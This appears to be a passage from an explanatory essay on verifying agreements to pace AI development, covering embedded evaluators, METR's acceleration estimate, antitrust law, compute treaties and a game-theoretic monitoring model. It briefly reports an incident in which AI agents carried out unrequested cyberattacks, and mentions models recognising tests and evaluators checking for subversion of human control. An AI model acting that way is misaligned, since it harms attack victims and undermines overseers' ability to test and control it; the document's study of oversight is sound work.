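Evidence about the technology could still change that side's preference. In the simple model, a side that raises its estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% no longer wants to build when its rival has stopped. Tests of what an AI might do could therefore matter more than inspections of a rival, but only if both sides trust the results.

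## Could verification hold an agreement between AI developers together?

If AI developers would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down, someone has to be able to catch them in time to respond. In late 2026, the closest thing to such a check is a small number of outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Governments have no comparable way to check each other's AI projects, although researchers have drafted several schemes.

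### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps so that safety research could keep up. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks.

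Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. In the Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. This happened during development, so tests of the final model could not have caught it.

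An agreement about pace needs inside access even more than a safety test does, because the agreement limits what a company does between releases, and outsiders can learn little about that from a finished model.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. But it can make METR remove confidential information.

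The pledge is unconditional, but it doesn't leave Anthropic as exposed as an unconditional promise to slow down would. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but can still move as fast as before. The pledge is also voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it, though its reputation would suffer somewhat. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would bind every leading company. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems may help to build their successors, and pace development more generally. Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

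### Have rivals matched Anthropic?

OpenAI has done so in part. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would start work.

The evaluators embedded at OpenAI work on narrower terms than its employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will first examine a single large training run. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no evaluator can read the company's internal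 messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its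 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google and Meta have given METR less access, but both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Narrow access is a serious weakness in an agreement about pace. A company that decides which projects the evaluators see can keep to the rules in those projects and break them elsewhere, much as a program can cooperate on the inputs a tester tries and defect on the rest. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access, which is a partial remedy because rivals would at least know what had not been examined.

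### What METR could confirm

METR's work at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows how much an outsider can learn on better terms. METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of two and a half people working full time at the company. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

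METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main statistical estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Outsiders could not have established this from public information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone are consistent with a single sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

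METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it was less alarming than the evidence behind it. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

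The public can check much less of this than METR could. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on it.

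The redactions illustrate the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where information that would reassure a rival could also help it. METR's right to announce the redactions helps because readers who know that evidence is missing can allow for it. But a rival still has to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the rival's own experts might have reached a different conclusion.

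METR also relied on data and staff that Anthropic made available, and a company cheating on an agreement would have good reason to hold something back. The estimate is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. If the companies had agreed to progress no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, METR's report would have raised suspicion without proving a breach. A limit on something evaluators can count, such as the computing power used in a training run, would be easier to enforce.

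### The law against agreeing

An agreement between companies to slow down together could be illegal even if good evaluators verified it. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint promise to develop products more slowly could resemble a cartel's promise to restrict output. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

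Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Exchanging information carries a similar legal risk. Danish concrete producers were able to charge more once they could see one another's prices, and AI companies that knew one another's release plans might also find it easier to avoid competing.

These rules leave several options open. Each company can invite evaluators on its own, as Anthropic did. An evaluator that works at several companies can report whether each is complying without passing on the details. If a law imposes the same limit on every company, they don't need to agree with one another. But a national law can't bind a foreign rival, so Amodei's last step depends on agreements between states.

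### Checks between states

The most detailed proposals rely on computing power because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as a test case. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

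During the pause, each side declares how much compute it has. A cheating state could leave some of its chips out of the declaration, so inspectors count the chips at the sites they know about and audit the data centres to check what the chips are doing. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and each side opens its research to the other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that relies on similar checks. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit well below what leading models had already used. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence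 closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

MIRI's researchers thought their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. For example, if developers learn to train a dangerous model with less compute, a fixed compute limit would no longer prevent it, and a smaller hidden cluster would be enough to train it. Gan treats the technical effectiveness of declarations, training records and inspections as an open question.

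Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to conceal, like the warships that the great powers managed to limit between the world wars. It is much harder to establish how they are used. Gan points out that serving customers, improving capabilities and researching safety all use the same chips, so even a correct count of chips would not show what they are being used for, which matters most. Trusted hardware could in principle report what a chip has run, but it would have to resist tampering by the government that controls the data centre.

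So far the two governments have taken much smaller steps. Amodei's second essay mentions American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### How much monitoring deters cheating?

Checks don't have to be perfect to deter cheating, and Gan's model shows how good they would have to be. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly resume improving its AI. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

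| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. Gan gets these numbers by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology another 4, which the two share equally unless one cheats successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The payoff from mutual restraint is therefore R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and the payoff from successful cheating is T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

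The countries first agree on a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheating country. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, whatever happens afterwards. If evidence of cheating emerges within the response window of w months, the other country resumes development and both get P. Otherwise, the cheating country gets T.

When findings arrive at random, the chance that a cheat escapes detection for w months is e⁻ᵐʷ. Cheating is therefore worth

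P + (T − P)e⁻ᵐʷ,

and this is no more than R if

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

The cost of monitoring cancels out because a country bears it whether or not it cheats. With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a cheat and would have only a 32% chance of doing so within the 12-month window.

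That is enough because, compared with keeping the agreement, a developer gains 0.7 by cheating successfully but loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of timely detection is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. In general, the chance must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is also the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation under grim trigger.

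The countries must also be willing to pay. Neither will accept an agreement that leaves it with less than the 1 it would get from racing, so the cost can't exceed R − P:

m ≤ (R − P)/27 = 0.0556.

At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, so both do better by signing.

However, deterring a country that weighs the odds is a modest standard. If a country cheats anyway, perhaps because it values winning more than the model assumes, it succeeds 68% of the time. Even the most expensive monitoring that both countries would accept catches only 49% of attempts to cheat in time. Limiting an attempt's chance of success to 10% would require an m of 0.19 and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the whole agreement is worth to it.

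### Why time runs out

The response window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. The follower can catch up by doing its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's knowledge, but it has less left to absorb as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

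Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips. In the model, their compute doubles every six months and their research capacity doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the gap sooner. The table shows how this affects the cost of deterrence; neither country will accept a cost above 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying |
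|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than bear that cost. An inspector who saw only that the gap hadn't changed would have no sign that the agreement was in danger.

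The agreement lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper and when countries can resume development quickly after a finding. The next table shows the last month in which the agreement can hold, depending on how long a country needs to resume.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
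| Double | Never | Never | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford it until the catch-up time falls to 3.4 months, and the agreement holds at least until month 31.8. After that, the model no longer applies, because the leader will resume on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can afford it only while the catch-up time is at least 13.8 months, and it starts at 12.

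The delay would include the time needed to confirm a suspicion. METR's assessment of Anthropic took nearly three months from start to publication. Interpolating between Gan's catch-up times puts the last month at about 7 for a three-month delay.

The window shrinks only while compute grows, so countries could slow the shrinking by limiting the number of new chips as well as their use. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Gan suggests verifying that both countries do the same safety research during the pause. In his simulations of a 36-month pause, this reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applied to the game, it raises R from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

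### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example has far less research capacity than the leader and depends on the leader's discoveries. A stronger rival leaves less time to respond. The table keeps the lag at six months but varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
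|---|---|---|
| 81% from the leader's knowledge | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, but keeps pace by its own research | 6.0 | Never |
| None, and has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.4 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

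When the two countries are exactly equal in capability, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. If the other country can still respond until the cheater has a substantial lead, the size of that lead determines how long the agreement lasts. Gan measures the required lead in months of progress at full speed. An agreement could not begin if the required lead were six months, but it would hold until month 5.7 if the lead were nine months and until month 12.4 if it were 12 months.

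This is compatible with Roussel and colleagues' finding that a clear lead can rule out a joint pause. They ask whether each state would want to pause, whereas Gan assumes that both do and asks whether they could detect cheating in time. A lead helps with detection because the follower has to close the gap before it can do any damage.

Unequal stakes also weaken Gan's agreement. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The agreement would then last only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9.

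### When the punishment is too dangerous

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other country would resume development when it caught the cheating. Under the payoffs above it would, because it gets 1 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. But those payoffs are based on much lower risks than those in the scenario from which Gan takes his technical assumptions, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe.

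If the risk is 80%, the victim's threat to resume development isn't credible. Resuming would recover a share of control worth 2, but the victim would have only a one in five chance of surviving, so the expected gain is 0.4. The extra cost of development alone is 0.6. The victim does better to let the cheat win, and since the cheat can foresee this, even perfect detection won't deter it.

The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The countries would need some way to get through the first six months without a credible threat.

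A lower risk makes the threat believable but gives developers less reason to cooperate. If a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement fails in month 0.1, or in month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In the simpler models of a single decision, greater danger makes a joint pause easier, but in this model it also makes the punishment harder to carry out.

Part of this difficulty arises because the model lets a country that discovers cheating only restart or wait. Real governments could also cut off chip exports or impose sanctions. These penalties might be credible even when a race would be suicidal, though they would have to hurt enough to outweigh the prize.

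### How far to trust the numbers

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He says there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how long such an agreement might last, and negotiators could not use it as a forecast.

The model also assumes that a follower wins by passing the point where the leader paused. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated for the whole pause would get ahead for a while, but the leader would overtake it after restarting and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The follower would gain from this kind of cheating only if the temporary lead were useful in itself, for example as a military advantage.

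The model assumes that every finding is true. Mistakes would make an agreement harder to sustain, as they do in other repeated games. If there were a 10% chance that a false accusation ended the pause and restarted the race, cooperation would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, before the cost of monitoring. The chance of catching a real cheat in time would then have to rise from 32% to 39% for the agreement to hold.

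In the model, inspections cost money but reveal no secrets. Anthropic's redactions suggest that this assumption is unrealistic. If inspectors carried knowledge from the leader to the follower, the follower could catch up sooner, so the inspections themselves would shorten the response window. In Gan's simulations, halving the flow of knowledge lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The open research in Plan A would shorten the catch-up time.

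The benefits of a pause are uncertain too. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower carries on with its weaker safety research, the same pause only cuts the risk from 99% to 79%.

Some of the model's omissions could make it too pessimistic. It covers only one round of decisions, but countries that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it. Monitoring might also become cheaper during the pause, which would offset some of the lost time.

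Even under favourable assumptions, cooperation in the model is possible but not guaranteed. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. If both cheat, each ends up with 0.14 instead of the 1 it would have got without an agreement, since monitoring has already reduced each country's payoff by 0.86.
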